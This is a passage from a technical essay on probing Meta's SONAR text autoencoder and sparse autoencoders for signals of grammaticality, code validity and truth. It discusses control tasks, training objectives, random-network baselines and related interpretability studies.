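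A control task needs some adaptation, because SONAR produces one vector per text and almost no text occurs twice. The labels should depend on word position rather than on which words a text contains, since a sentence and its jumbled version contain the same words. A researcher could toss a coin for each first word, so that every text beginning with "the" gets one label and every text beginning with "chased" might get the other, then train the probe on these labels and test it on new texts with the same first words. If the probe scores near 50%, it cannot easily learn facts about position from the embedding, and the encoder probably contributed more than a record of word order. If it scores near 93%, the probe could have learned English word order by itself, though this would not prove that it did.

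For code, the researcher should toss a coin to label each kind of function, such as printing a greeting, adding to a dictionary or dividing two numbers. If the probe, trained on these labels, scores highly on new functions of the same kinds, it can memorise arbitrary facts about what a function does, and it could have reached 96% on the real labels without detecting validity. With few kinds of function, some sets of tosses will resemble the real labels by chance, so the researcher should average the score over many sets.

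Measuring code length takes little extra work. It only requires training the probe on 10, 20, 40 and more examples and adding up the bits needed at each step. If the real labels need far fewer bits than the control labels, the distinction is easy to find in the embedding. Similar lengths would suggest that the probe is learning the distinction piece by piece.

Applying Jin and Rinard's idea here would require an altered grammar as regular as English. Reversed English is a good candidate because "ball the chased dog the" follows strict rules and keeps every word next to the same neighbours. One probe would be trained to separate normal sentences from jumbled ones, and another to separate reversed sentences from jumbled ones, with the same number of training examples. Equal scores would mean that the encoder doesn't favour English word order and that the probe can learn either set of rules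 from examples. A clearly higher score for normal English would mean that the encoder supplied part of the distinction, though that part could be familiarity rather than grammar.

For code, the altered rule could be that dividing by 7 crashes and dividing by 0 is harmless. The researcher would write functions that divide by 0, by 7 or by other numbers, some with zeros and sevens in harmless places, and train probes on the same embeddings with each rule's labels. If a probe learns the false rule as accurately as the real one, it is relying on a record of the digits, and its success with the real rule is no evidence that SONAR represents validity. If it learns the real rule much better, the encoder may treat division by zero as special, or the digit 0 may be easier to detect in the embeddings than 7. Repeating the comparison with addition, where neither digit causes a crash, would separate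 these explanations, because an equally large advantage for zero there would suggest that the digit is responsible.

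## Did training for reconstruction put the signal there?

Even if Nellessen's grammar probe passed all of these tests, and its 93% accuracy reflected something SONAR's encoder had learned, the encoder might not have learned it by reconstructing text. Reconstruction was only a small part of the encoder's training.

### How Meta trained SONAR

Duquenne and colleagues started from NLLB 1B, a translation model with 24 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers. Its decoder had access to the encoder's output for every input token. They replaced these outputs with their average, a single vector, and trained the network for another 100,000 updates on the translated sentence pairs that NLLB had learned from. *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* informally estimates that this further training used about 100 billion tokens.

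The loss for the final model has three terms:

loss = translation + 0.1 × alignment + 0.01 × denoising

The translation term works like the reconstruction loss, except that the target is a sentence in another language. The alignment term is the mean squared difference between the embeddings of a sentence and its translation. Duquenne and colleagues do not say how they damaged the sentences for the denoising term.

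SONAR's final loss does not include plain copying, where the input and target are the same sentence. If the translation and denoising losses were equally large, denoising would make up about 1% of their weighted sum. How much each term changed the encoder depends on its gradients as well as its weight. Still, SONAR is closer to a translation model with a single-vector bottleneck than to an autoencoder.

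### Copying scores under different objectives

Duquenne and colleagues chose this loss after comparing several combinations, and they measured how well each version copied its input with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100. BLEU takes the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference text, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It is the geometric mean of the four shares, with a penalty if the output is too short. (The SONAR evaluation uses a variant that counts word pieces.)

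For example, suppose the original is "The old dog chased the ball across the park" and the copy has "followed" instead of "chased". Eight of the nine words match, but the change breaks two of the eight pairs, three of the seven triples and four of the six runs of four:

BLEU = 100 × (8/9 × 6/8 × 4/7 × 2/6)^(1/4) ≈ 60

One harmless substitution costs 40 points, so a low score can mean that the decoder paraphrased the sentence rather than lost its content.

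The results below are averages over 200 languages. The last column gives the error rate in a search task, where the embedding of a foreign sentence should be closest to that of its English translation. The candidates include altered versions of the translation, for example with a different name or number.

| Training objectives | Copying (BLEU) | Translation into English (BLEU) | Search errors (%) |
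|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 28.6 | 33.2 | 19.6 |
| Translation + plain copying | 94.6 | 17.6 | 65.7 |
| Translation + 0.1 × denoising | 41.6 | 31.6 | 26.2 |
| Translation + 0.1 × alignment | 27.2 | 31.7 | 14.3 |
| Final SONAR loss | 32.4 | 32.9 | 15.2 |
| Final loss, then further decoder training | 41.7 | 32.7 | 15.2 |

The final model copies only 3.8 points better than a version that was never trained to copy. A version with plain copying in the loss scored 94.6, even though it trained for only half as many updates. A single vector can therefore hold ordinary sentences almost word for word, and Duquenne and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is not a hard limit. Like the earlier estimate from added noise, this weakens the compression argument for SONAR. However, the test sentences were all ordinary text, and jumbled ones might not fit as easily.

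The last two rows share an encoder. After training it, Duquenne and colleagues froze it and trained only the decoder for another 50,000 updates, which raised the copying score by 9.3 points. The embeddings didn't change, so any probe would give the same results before and after. So better reconstruction is not evidence that the vector contains a clearer signal.

Training on plain copying also made search errors more than three times as common. Duquenne and colleagues attribute this to the encoder learning separate representations for different languages. A grammar probe fitted on English would then probably transfer poorly to other languages. If so, the transfer Nellessen observed in SONAR depends on translation and alignment, and the SONAR version that reconstructs best would be the least likely to show it.

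### What each objective could do to a grammar signal

Training on translation rewards an encoder for representing grammar. In German, "The dog chased the ball" becomes "Der Hund jagte den Ball", where the articles mark who did the chasing and what was chased. The encoder must preserve enough of the sentence structure for the decoder to choose the right articles. In "Ball the chased dog the", the roles are unclear, so the embedding may lack something that the embeddings of ordinary sentences share. A probe could detect this absence, and the signal would then be a by-product of training on translation.

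Translation can also teach an encoder to ignore errors. Part of the NLLB data comes from back-translation, in which a machine translates a genuine sentence and its output becomes the input, with the original as the target. The inputs therefore contain mistakes that the targets lack. Decoding is easier if the encoder represents a clumsy sentence the same way as a fluent one with the same meaning.

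The alignment term adds to this pressure when one sentence in a pair is clumsy and the other is fluent. It pulls their embeddings together, penalising any difference that marks the clumsy one. When both sentences are fluent, the term has no direct effect on whether embeddings encode clumsiness.

Denoising could erase the signal if the encoder repairs the damaged text, or strengthen it if the decoder does the repairs and works better when the encoding marks the text as damaged. Nellessen's 93% shows that the encoder doesn't completely repair jumbled sentences, but it doesn't show that denoising created the signal. The type of damage also matters, because an encoder trained to fill in missing words may have learned little about words in the wrong order.

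Two versions in the table would help settle this, because their losses differ only in the denoising term. Adding that term to translation and alignment raised the copying score from 27.2 to 32.4. A researcher with access to both encoders could fit the same grammar probe to each. If the probe were more accurate on the encoder trained with denoising, denoising would be responsible for the difference. If it were about 93% accurate on both, the signal would have to come from translation, alignment or the starting weights.

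### Indirect supervision

SONAR's starting weights already had much of the structure the final model is known for. When Duquenne and colleagues averaged the encoder outputs of NLLB 1B without any further training, the nearest English embedding was the wrong sentence 3.7% of the time on an easier version of the search task. The final SONAR model was wrong 1.4% of the time. The grammar signal may also predate SONAR. A researcher could check by averaging NLLB's outputs in the same way and training Nellessen's probe on them. An accuracy of 93% would mean that neither denoising nor the bottleneck was necessary for the signal.

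Other text autoencoders have the same complication. *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* describes AUTOBOT, which takes its encoder from the language model RoBERTa. The encoder is frozen, and only the pooling and the decoder are trained to restore damaged text, so training for reconstruction cannot have put a signal in the encoder's layers. Contra Bottleneck T5 also starts from a pretrained language model.

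The training text is a further source of indirect supervision. Human translators write grammatical sentences, so each translated pair comes with a fluent target that somebody produced on purpose. Automatic searches for matching sentences also select text, since noisy fragments are less likely to have a good match. Nobody labels any sentence as grammatical, yet these choices make the training data more grammatical than raw text and errors less familiar to the encoder. (Language models that receive rewards for passing tests get far more direct information about correctness.)

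Even plain copying would not remove this influence, because most published text is grammatical. So the claim that correctness emerged from reconstruction can only mean that it emerged from reconstructing mostly correct text.

### A successor without a reconstruction loss

*Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor from Meta that is even less like an autoencoder. Its encoder starts from Llama 3.2 1B, an existing language model. The researchers first trained it to translate among 200 languages, with a decoder that had access to every token. They then added the single-vector bottleneck, again with 1,024 entries, and combined translation with a contrastive loss, which moves the vectors of translations closer together and those of other sentences further apart.

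In the next stage, the encoder also had to separate each sentence from five near misses written by another language model. For "It was carrying a special mission unit", these include "It was not carrying a special mission unit" and "It was carrying 12 special mission units". The near misses are well-formed, so this stage mainly rewards attention to meaning, including negation and numbers. Finally, a copy of the encoder learned thousands of further language varieties by matching the original encoder's embeddings. The copy sometimes had to match the original's embedding of the same English sentence, but no decoder had to rebuild the text.

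The successor also received indirect supervision about code. Janeiro and colleagues split programs in seven languages into snippets along their syntax trees, the structures that a parser builds from code. This method favours code that parses. Llama 3.3 70B then described each snippet in plain language, and the network learned to translate the code into these descriptions. One describes a script that checks whether a particular setting is true. This training encourages an encoder to represent what code does.

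For ordinary language, they filtered the translated pairs with an automatic quality score. In the first stage, they discarded machine-made pairs that scored more than one standard deviation below the average for a set of high-quality translations. For other pairs, the cutoff was three standard deviations below that average. For the contrastive stages, they dropped the machine-made pairs and removed duplicates, which cut about 85% of the data.

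Running Nellessen's probes on this encoder would test whether reconstruction is necessary. If they did as well as on SONAR, that would show that a correctness signal can arise without a reconstruction loss, but not that reconstruction alone is too weak to produce one. A better score on code would be hard to interpret, because the two encoders differ in starting weights, objectives and amount of code.

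Janeiro and colleagues separated these contributions for another property. In short training runs, they added one component at a time and measured errors on the harder search task. The error rate was 99.9% with the starting weights and 51.6% after translation training. Adding the contrastive loss lowered it to 16.2%, adding translation through the bottleneck lowered it to 9.0%, and adding the near misses lowered it to 7.1%. Repeating this sequence with a grammar probe at each step would show which component makes well-formedness readable.

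### Encoders that have learned nothing

The simplest control for training is an encoder with random weights. Besides the untrained and copying encoders described earlier, Conneau and colleagues probed encoders trained on several other objectives. The copying, translation and parsing encoders learned from the same source text, so this is the closest existing study to a fair comparison of objectives. The table adds the other objectives to the swapped-word results, in per cent:

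| Training | Recurrent, last state | Recurrent, maximum | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 70.6 | 62.0 |
| Copying | 62.0 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| Translation (range over three target languages) | 58.8–62.3 | 71.7–73.7 | 67.9–72.3 |
| Predicting the next sentence | 60.1 | 73.8 | 73.4 |
| Judging entailment | 54.5 | 65.1 | 70.7 |
| Producing parse trees | 78.6 | 82.1 | 83.6 |

Encoders trained to copy scored about as well as those trained to translate, averaging 68.6% and 67.8% across the architectures, while untrained encoders averaged 60.8%. If this pattern also holds for large modern encoders, SONAR could have gained a grammar signal of similar strength from reconstruction, without translation training. Training to produce parse trees raised the average to 81.4%, so these encoders could represent much more about word order when the training objective required it. One encoder scored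 lower after training on entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another) than it did untrained.

The differences between copying and translation are small, and each figure appears to come from a single trained encoder. With 10,000 test sentences, the standard error of a difference between two scores near 71% is about 0.6 points if the errors are independent. A gap of one or two points could easily come from a different random start.

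Training to copy sentences also made their length easier for probes to read. For the recurrent encoder with max pooling, accuracy at classifying sentences by length rose from 73.3% to 99.1%. Autoencoders seem to make length especially easy to read, so if the correct and incorrect examples in a dataset differ in length, a probe may detect length rather than correctness.

Training had the opposite effect on word identity. The probe had to decide which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, and its accuracy fell from 88.8% before training to 17.5% after, even though the encoder was trained to reproduce every word. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the encoder stored the words in a complex form that their probe could not easily read. This is strong evidence that training for reconstruction does not necessarily make the information it preserves readable.

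Their task with odd replacement words, such as "spoonful" for "ploy", shows why untrained encoders are a useful control. The same recurrent encoder scored 73.3% with random weights and 73.4% after learning to copy, while human judges reached 81.2%. Random weights cannot contain knowledge of which English words make sense together, so the result must depend on something else, such as the ready-made word vectors, the probe's 100,000 training examples or traces of the replacement. The untrained encoder's probe also labelled 83% of the sentences as altered, although only about half were, so it was not judging them as people do.

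A control for SONAR should randomize the token vectors as well as the layers above them, to rule out the influence of ready-made vectors. A second control, with trained token vectors and random layers, would also be worth running. The difference between the two controls would measure what the trained token vectors contribute, and the difference between the second control and the full encoder would measure what training added in the layers that combine the tokens.

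### How random networks can look trained

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of control to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained some SAEs on the activations of Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and others on the activations of Pythia networks with random weights.

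They made the random networks in several ways. One used the weights from before Pythia's training began. Two others used new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one of these two kept the trained token vectors. As a further control, they gave the trained network a fresh random vector every time a token occurred, so a word such as "dog" no longer had a consistent input.

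To score a feature, a language model wrote a description of it from the texts that activated it most strongly. The model then used the description to distinguish texts with the correct words marked from texts with the wrong words marked. In the largest Pythia model, the AUCs for trained and random networks overlapped, and only the control with inconsistent inputs was close to 0.5. In the smallest Pythia model, the random networks did worse than the trained ones.

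The features differed more than these scores suggest. Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while the later layers of the trained network had features that responded to a wider range. Random layers preserve which tokens went in, which is enough to make many features easy to describe. Heap and colleagues conclude that high scores do not prove an SAE has found something the network learned, but they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

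The choice of random weights also affected the comparison. Networks with redrawn weights resembled the trained network more closely than its random initialization did, perhaps because their weights had the same overall size as the trained ones. SONAR was initialized from NLLB, not from random weights, so a researcher would have to redraw its weights to create a random baseline. Matching the mean and variance of the trained weights would make that baseline more demanding.

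In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction in activation space. In one baseline, they froze the decoder's directions at random values, and in another they froze the encoder's weights. In a third, milder baseline, they let the directions change but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. They still trained all three for reconstruction, mainly on activations from Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model.

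The mild baseline scored close to an ordinary SAE: 0.79 against 0.85 for the share of variance reconstructed, 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model's factual answers. But a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, so up to 36% of its squared length can come from training, and calling such directions random is misleading. With fully frozen directions, the share of variance reconstructed fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62, both well below the ordinary SAE's scores.

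The result most relevant to correctness probes comes from Korznikov and colleagues, who chose the single best feature for each of several concepts, such as sentiment or programming language, and trained a probe on it. In one comparison, the ordinary SAE and one with fully frozen decoder directions both scored 0.70, where guessing gives 0.50. With tens of thousands of random features, some will point in a useful direction by luck. Learning better directions for reconstruction added almost nothing, since the concepts were already readable in the language model's activations. None of these concepts was correctness, but a SONAR feature that responds to broken code should also be compared with random features.

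They also ran a test on synthetic data, where they knew the true features. They built 100-number vectors from 3,200 hidden features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the hidden features, almost all of them the most common ones, while the best type recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the best type recovered 99.9%. Training for reconstruction can therefore find the true features under favourable conditions, but it tends to miss rare ones. If the same holds for text autoencoders, a rare feature such as one for illegal chess moves would be among the first they missed.

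### Removing the concept from the training data

A random network shows how much of the signal is present without training. To test whether a particular kind of example matters, a researcher can remove it from the data and train the network again. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2012), Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a large autoencoder on unlabelled frames from YouTube videos and found a unit that responded selectively to faces. When they removed images with faces and trained again, the best unit in the new network was much worse at detecting faces.

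This is good evidence that the face detector came from seeing faces and not just from the architecture. It is weaker evidence that reconstruction was responsible, because another objective might also have produced a face detector from the same images. The researchers also needed labelled test images to find the best unit.

Removing grammar from text is harder, because nearly every sentence contains some. One option is to shuffle the words in every training sentence, which keeps the vocabulary and sentence lengths but destroys most of the word order. An autoencoder trained on this text can learn to store words in any order, but it can't learn which orders are grammatical in English. If a grammar probe did as well on this encoder as on one trained on normal text, the probe would be learning English grammar from its labels.

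For addition, the researcher could keep every sum in the training text but shuffle the answers among them. Each number would appear as often as before, and only the pairing of sums with answers would change. A probe that still scored 76% could not be relying on arithmetic learned from those sums. For code, the researcher could remove every program that divides, then test whether the encoder still separates functions that divide by zero from those that divide by other numbers.

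### Training the same encoder on different objectives

None of these controls can isolate the effect of reconstruction. A direct test would train encoders from scratch with the same text, tokens, architecture, vector length and random starting weights, and change only the objective. The examples below show what each network would receive and produce.

| Objective | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| None | No training | No training |
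| Copying | The dog chased the ball | The dog chased the ball |
| Denoising | The chased dog the ball | The dog chased the ball |
| Translation | The dog chased the ball | Der Hund jagte den Ball |
| Copying jumbled text | Ball the chased dog the | Ball the chased dog the |

Another version should combine translation with alignment, since SONAR used both. The researcher would then freeze every encoder and train the same probes on the same examples, including matched sets such as the four sentences about dogs near a house. A classifier that uses only word pairs would serve as the surface baseline.

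If training to reconstruct ordinary text produces a signal for well-formedness, the encoder trained to copy should score higher than the untrained encoder, the encoder trained on jumbled text and the word-pair baseline. If the encoder trained to translate beats all three and the copying encoder doesn't, the signal in SONAR would probably come from indirect supervision. If the denoising encoder scores lower than the copying encoder, that would suggest that training to repair damaged text erases the signal. These patterns could differ between grammar, code and sums, so each needs its own comparison.

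Duquenne and colleagues found that copying converged much faster than their other objectives, so encoders with the same number of updates may be at different stages of learning. It would be better to probe them at regular intervals during training and compare the whole curves. A translation network is also trained on text in a second language, unlike a network that copies only English. Training the copying network to copy both languages would remove this advantage. Each objective needs several runs with different random starts, because the differences between objectives could be small.

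Conneau and colleagues came close to this design, but they used ready-made word vectors, nonlinear probes and only one test of word order with a simple surface cue. Their recurrent encoders had about 4 million parameters, and they trained on about 2 million sentences per language pair for translation, so a small version of the full experiment would take little compute by current standards.

Larger encoders of nearly the right kind have existed since 2022. According to *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders*, Cideron and colleagues at Google trained single-vector autoencoders on web text with three objectives: copying sentences, restoring sentences with missing words, and recovering sentences that had been translated into another language and back. Some of these encoders started from a pretrained model, and none can be downloaded. Probing a set like this, with an untrained encoder for comparison,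 would come much closer to showing what reconstruction contributes than probing SONAR alone again.

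## Do autoencoders of language-model activations carry correctness?

Researchers have trained many autoencoders on the internal vectors of language models rather than on whole sentences. Most are sparse autoencoders (SAEs), like the ones for SONAR. They learn only to reconstruct, without labels, yet papers report SAE features that respond to ungrammatical sentences, faulty code or names the model does not know. The language model had already learned a great deal before anyone trained an SAE on it, so these features may not be evidence that correctness emerges from reconstruction.

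### What the SAE loss rewards

An SAE receives an activation x, the vector that a language model computes for one token at one layer. Its encoder turns x into a much longer list of feature strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. Each feature has a fixed direction d, and the decoder adds up the active ones:

x̂ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

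The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second adds a fixed penalty λ for each active feature. This is the loss used to train Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models that several of the studies below used. Other SAEs enforce sparsity differently, for example by allowing only a fixed number of active features.

Suppose the penalty λ for each active feature is 0.01, and three active features leave a squared error of 0.20, for a loss of 0.23. A fourth feature that cuts the squared error to 0.195 would raise the loss to 0.235, so training discourages it. Likewise, a feature for incorrect text that removes a component of length δ from the error lowers the loss only when δ² is greater than λ.

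*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, distinguishes recovering a particular property from achieving good reconstruction. In one synthetic experiment it describes, a sparse autoencoder recovered 98.4% of 128 known features when it could use 20 at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50, even though being able to use more makes reconstruction easier.

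### The inheritance problem

Let e be the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, x − x̂. For a linear probe with weights w,

w·x = w·x̂ + w·e

If the reconstruction is close enough to the original activation, the last term is small and the probe gives both nearly the same score. The reconstruction is a weighted sum of features, so a linear probe on the features can reproduce that score. An SAE that reconstructs activations well therefore preserves whatever information about correctness they held, and finding that information in its features does not show that reconstruction created it.

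An SAE could still make a property newly readable by a linear probe, even though it cannot add information, because its features switch on only above a threshold. In the earlier example of stored sums, a linear probe could not separate true sums from false ones with errors in both directions. If an SAE learned one feature for answers that are too high and another for answers that are too low, adding the two features would mark every false sum.

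A researcher can find out which of these happened by fitting the same kind of probe, on the same labelled examples, to the raw activations, the SAE features and the error vector e.

| Raw activations | SAE features | Error vector | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | The SAE passed the signal on |
| High | Low | High | The SAE left the signal out |
| High | High | High | The SAE passed on part of the signal |
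| Low | High | Low | The SAE made the signal easier to read |

Only the last row would be evidence that reconstruction contributes, and it needs another control. An SAE for the smallest GPT-2 model can have 24,576 features for an activation of 768 numbers, so a probe on all the features has 32 times as many weights as a probe on the activation and can memorise far more. Testing SAEs with random features, or SAEs trained on randomised networks, would show how much of the gain comes from the larger number of features.

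### What the activations already hold

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) probed 11 language models for truth. Their main dataset was TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions about common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. The model reads an answer someone else wrote, and the probe gets the activation at the answer's last token. The labels therefore describe the text, as they do for SONAR, not the model's own answers. The researchers kept all answers to a question on the same side of each train-test split.

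The three GPT-2 models were trained only to predict the next token. The other eight were also trained afterward to respond to requests, which is called instruction tuning.

| Model | Parameters | Instruction-tuned | Probe AUC | Best AUC in a small subspace (directions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | No | 0.80 | 0.76 (3) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | No | 0.84 | 0.79 (3) |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | No | 0.84 | 0.79 (3) |
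| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Yes | 0.93 | 0.90 (4) |
| Qwen2 | 1.5 billion | Yes | 0.91 | 0.87 (8) |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | Yes | 0.93 | 0.86 (3) |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | Yes | 0.97 | 0.92 (5) |
| Qwen2 | 7 billion | Yes | 0.94 | 0.90 (5) |
| Mistral | 7 billion | Yes | 0.92 | 0.90 (5) |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Yes | 0.92 | 0.93 (2) |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | Yes | 0.95 | 0.95 (2) |

For the last column, Cho and colleagues used the labels to find the directions that vary most closely with correctness, then probed only those. In every model, the probe did best with 2 to 8 directions and worse with more, so they concluded that the signal occupies very few dimensions. That conclusion may be too strong, because the main probes, which apparently used the full activations, beat the best small-subspace probe in nine of the eleven models, by 0.02 to 0.07. Some of the signal probably lies outside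 the small subspace.

Finding the signal also takes few labelled examples. On the smallest GPT-2, a rule that only compares an activation's distance to the average correct and average incorrect activations reached 0.69 with 25 labelled examples and 0.76 with 100. By the code-length argument, this suggests the probe did not have to learn the distinction piece by piece. But part of the signal may be superficial. In a separate run across the same model's layers, the AUC was already 0.63 at the bottom, where the network has done little processing, and rose to 0.77 at the top.

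Cho and colleagues also examined SAE features and reconstruction error, but did not compare them with the raw activations on equal terms. Of the 24,576 features in an SAE for the smallest GPT-2, 307 correlated significantly with correctness. The strongest had a correlation of 0.238, so it accounted for less than 6% of the variance in the labels, while linear probes accounted for more than 35%. This compares a single feature with a probe that can combine every entry of the activation. The SAE also came from layer 6, where a raw probe reached an AUC of only 0.70. Features associated with incorrect answers responded to hedging and abstract concepts, while those associated with correct answers responded to names and numbers, which seems more like a difference in style than in truth.

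They trained a small autoencoder on the activations and used the size of its reconstruction error as a score. The AUC was 0.53 for GPT-2, 0.55 for the smallest Llama and 0.56 for Mistral, so the score barely distinguished true answers from false ones. TruthfulQA is a hard test for such a score because common misconceptions are not unusual text. The score also ignores the error's direction, so a probe on the error vector might have done better.

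### How next-token prediction can produce a truth direction

If GPT-2 never received truth labels, its signal must have come from predicting text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A model can therefore give "the Earth is flat" a higher probability after text that claims the moon landing was a hoax.

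They tested this with sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute (for example "France, Paris, Churchill, British"). With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Someone who knows the facts but ignores the link between the two statements has to allow for a random second attribute every time. Someone who has checked the first statement knows what to expect. With many possible attributes, the saving on the second attribute is

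H(ρ) = −ρ log2 ρ − (1 − ρ) log2 (1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The researchers also worked out how a one-layer network makes the check. The network retrieves the attribute it memorised for the subject and subtracts the attribute given in the sequence. The two cancel if they match; otherwise, both remain in the activation. A normalisation step then rescales the activation to a fixed length. Suppose the part that predicts the second attribute has length 1 and the uncancelled remainder has length 2, at right angles to it. After rescaling to length 1, the predictive part has length 1 in a true sequence but only 1/√5, or about 0.45, in a false one. The network therefore predicts the second attribute more confidently after a true statement than after a false one, and a linear probe can tell the two apart.

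A one-layer network trained with ρ at 99% finished memorising in fewer than 1,000 batches, and the truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500. No truth direction appeared when every training sequence was true. Small transformers trained on pairs of simple factual sentences, again both true or both false, went through the same two phases.

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for signs of the mechanism in Llama 3 8B. They had the model complete a sentence about which language a person speaks, after two other sentences of the same kind. The model gave the correct answer a probability about 4.5 times lower when those two sentences were false than when they were true. A linear probe separated true from false sentences of this kind with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. These results fit the hypothesis, but a model that only imitates the pattern of its prompt would also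 become less accurate after false sentences.

Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a corpus of news articles, 2.1% of events were labeled "certain-false", and two events from the same article both had that label about twice as often as chance would predict. But such labels normally mark events that the text presents as not having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as false.

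### Would the same mechanism work in a text autoencoder?

The mechanism has two requirements, and training a network to copy its input meets neither very well. First, the network must memorise facts. Training it to predict "Paris" from "the capital of France is" rewards memorisation, but an encoder that must pass on the whole sentence can read "Paris" directly from its input.

Second, knowing whether the first statement is true must help with the second. A next-token model has not yet seen the second attribute, whereas an encoder has. It could still save space by storing one flag for both statements instead of one for each. With N possible attributes, the approximate cost in bits is

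separate flags: 2 × [H(ρ) + (1 − ρ) log2 N]

shared flag: H(ρ) + 2 × (1 − ρ) log2 N

The difference is again H(ρ), or 0.08 bits when 99% of texts are true. A next-token model's loss falls directly by this amount. A copying encoder benefits only if its vector is too small to store the attributes as they are, and SONAR's vector seems to have more than enough capacity.

Denoising could restore the incentive to judge truth. If the noise removes the word "British", the network has to infer it from the rest of the text, and judging whether the other statements are true, including later ones, would help. But denoising was only a small part of SONAR's training, and the noise may not have removed words. Translation shows the encoder every word of the source, so it provides little incentive to judge truth. The truth direction in language models is therefore weak evidence for one in SONAR.

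### Rewards for correct answers

Instruction tuning can add a more direct source of information about correctness. Developers train a model on good example answers and often reward it for answers that people prefer or, for code, that pass tests. Nobody labels the activations, but representing which answers are wrong helps the model avoid them. This training therefore supervises the activations indirectly, and an SAE trained on them inherits the effects.

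Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of size, because every model below a billion parameters in their study is untuned and every larger one is tuned. The AUC rises from 0.84 for GPT-2 Large to 0.93 for the smallest Llama, which has roughly 1.2 billion parameters, about 60% more. Size alone is unlikely to explain this increase, but the Llama model is also years newer and was trained on different text. Probing the same model before and after instruction tuning would be a much better test.

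GPT-2 reached 0.80 or more without rewards, so they are evidently not necessary for some signal. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found similar evidence for knowledge of people and places. It used SAEs trained on the untuned version of Gemma 2 and found some features that respond to known names and others that respond to unknown ones. One feature for unknown names is active for "Michael Joordan" but not "Michael Jordan". Google later trained the chat version partly on examples that encourage it to refuse when it lacks the facts. Strengthening the feature for unknown names made the smaller chat model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. The tuning seems to have used a distinction that was already in the untuned model.

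### SAE features against ordinary probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), is the most thorough comparison of SAE features with raw activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, including grammaticality, logical entailment and the correctness of answers to science questions, and ran most of their tests on Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared this with methods that used the raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

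They chose the best method for each task on validation data and scored only that one on the test data, so that test results could not influence the choice. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods helped. An SAE probe was chosen on 14 of 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also didn't help when training examples were limited or one class was rare. In a direct comparison with some training labels flipped, SAE probes did worse on average than logistic regression.

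A weak baseline could easily have made SAE probes look better than they were. When both methods used only the last token, SAE probes won 2.2% of comparisons. They won 19.6% when they could use every token and the baseline could not, but only 8.7% when the baseline also had a sensible way to combine tokens.

One task tested well-formedness directly, using CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable English. A single feature in an SAE with about a million features responded to ungrammatical text and reached an AUC of 0.76. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that many sentences on which the feature disagreed with the labels looked ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 labels, 25% were wrong according to a majority vote of three language models. On mislabelled sentences, the feature was more accurate than logistic regression on the raw activations.

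This is an advantage of learning without labels. The logistic regression had partly learned to reproduce the labelling errors, while the labels had served only to select the feature. But the comparison is biased towards the feature because it covers only sentences whose labels are supposedly wrong, and a method that depends less on the labels will tend to do better on those. The judges were also language models, so their judgements of what sounds odd may resemble Gemma's. Across all the sentences, the feature and the probe were about equally accurate.

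In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) examined a related property, whether the model has enough information to answer a question. Using an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model, they selected autoencoder features and trained linear probes on passages paired with answerable and unanswerable questions. On new examples from the same dataset, the best features reached about 0.8 accuracy, compared with 0.9 for linear probes on the raw activations.

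Both the SAE features and the linear probe transferred erratically to other datasets. Several features and the probe did well on equations with missing variables. On questions about celebrities, which the model must answer from its own knowledge, the probe did badly and some features did considerably better. Both methods did poorly on a set of yes-or-no questions. In an earlier layer, Heindrich and colleagues found good features for three of the other datasets by searching those datasets directly, but these were not the features they had selected using the original dataset. Combining several features improved accuracy on the original dataset but did not beat the best single feature on the others. The SAE had useful features for each dataset, but the researchers needed new labels to find them.

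### Labels choose the feature

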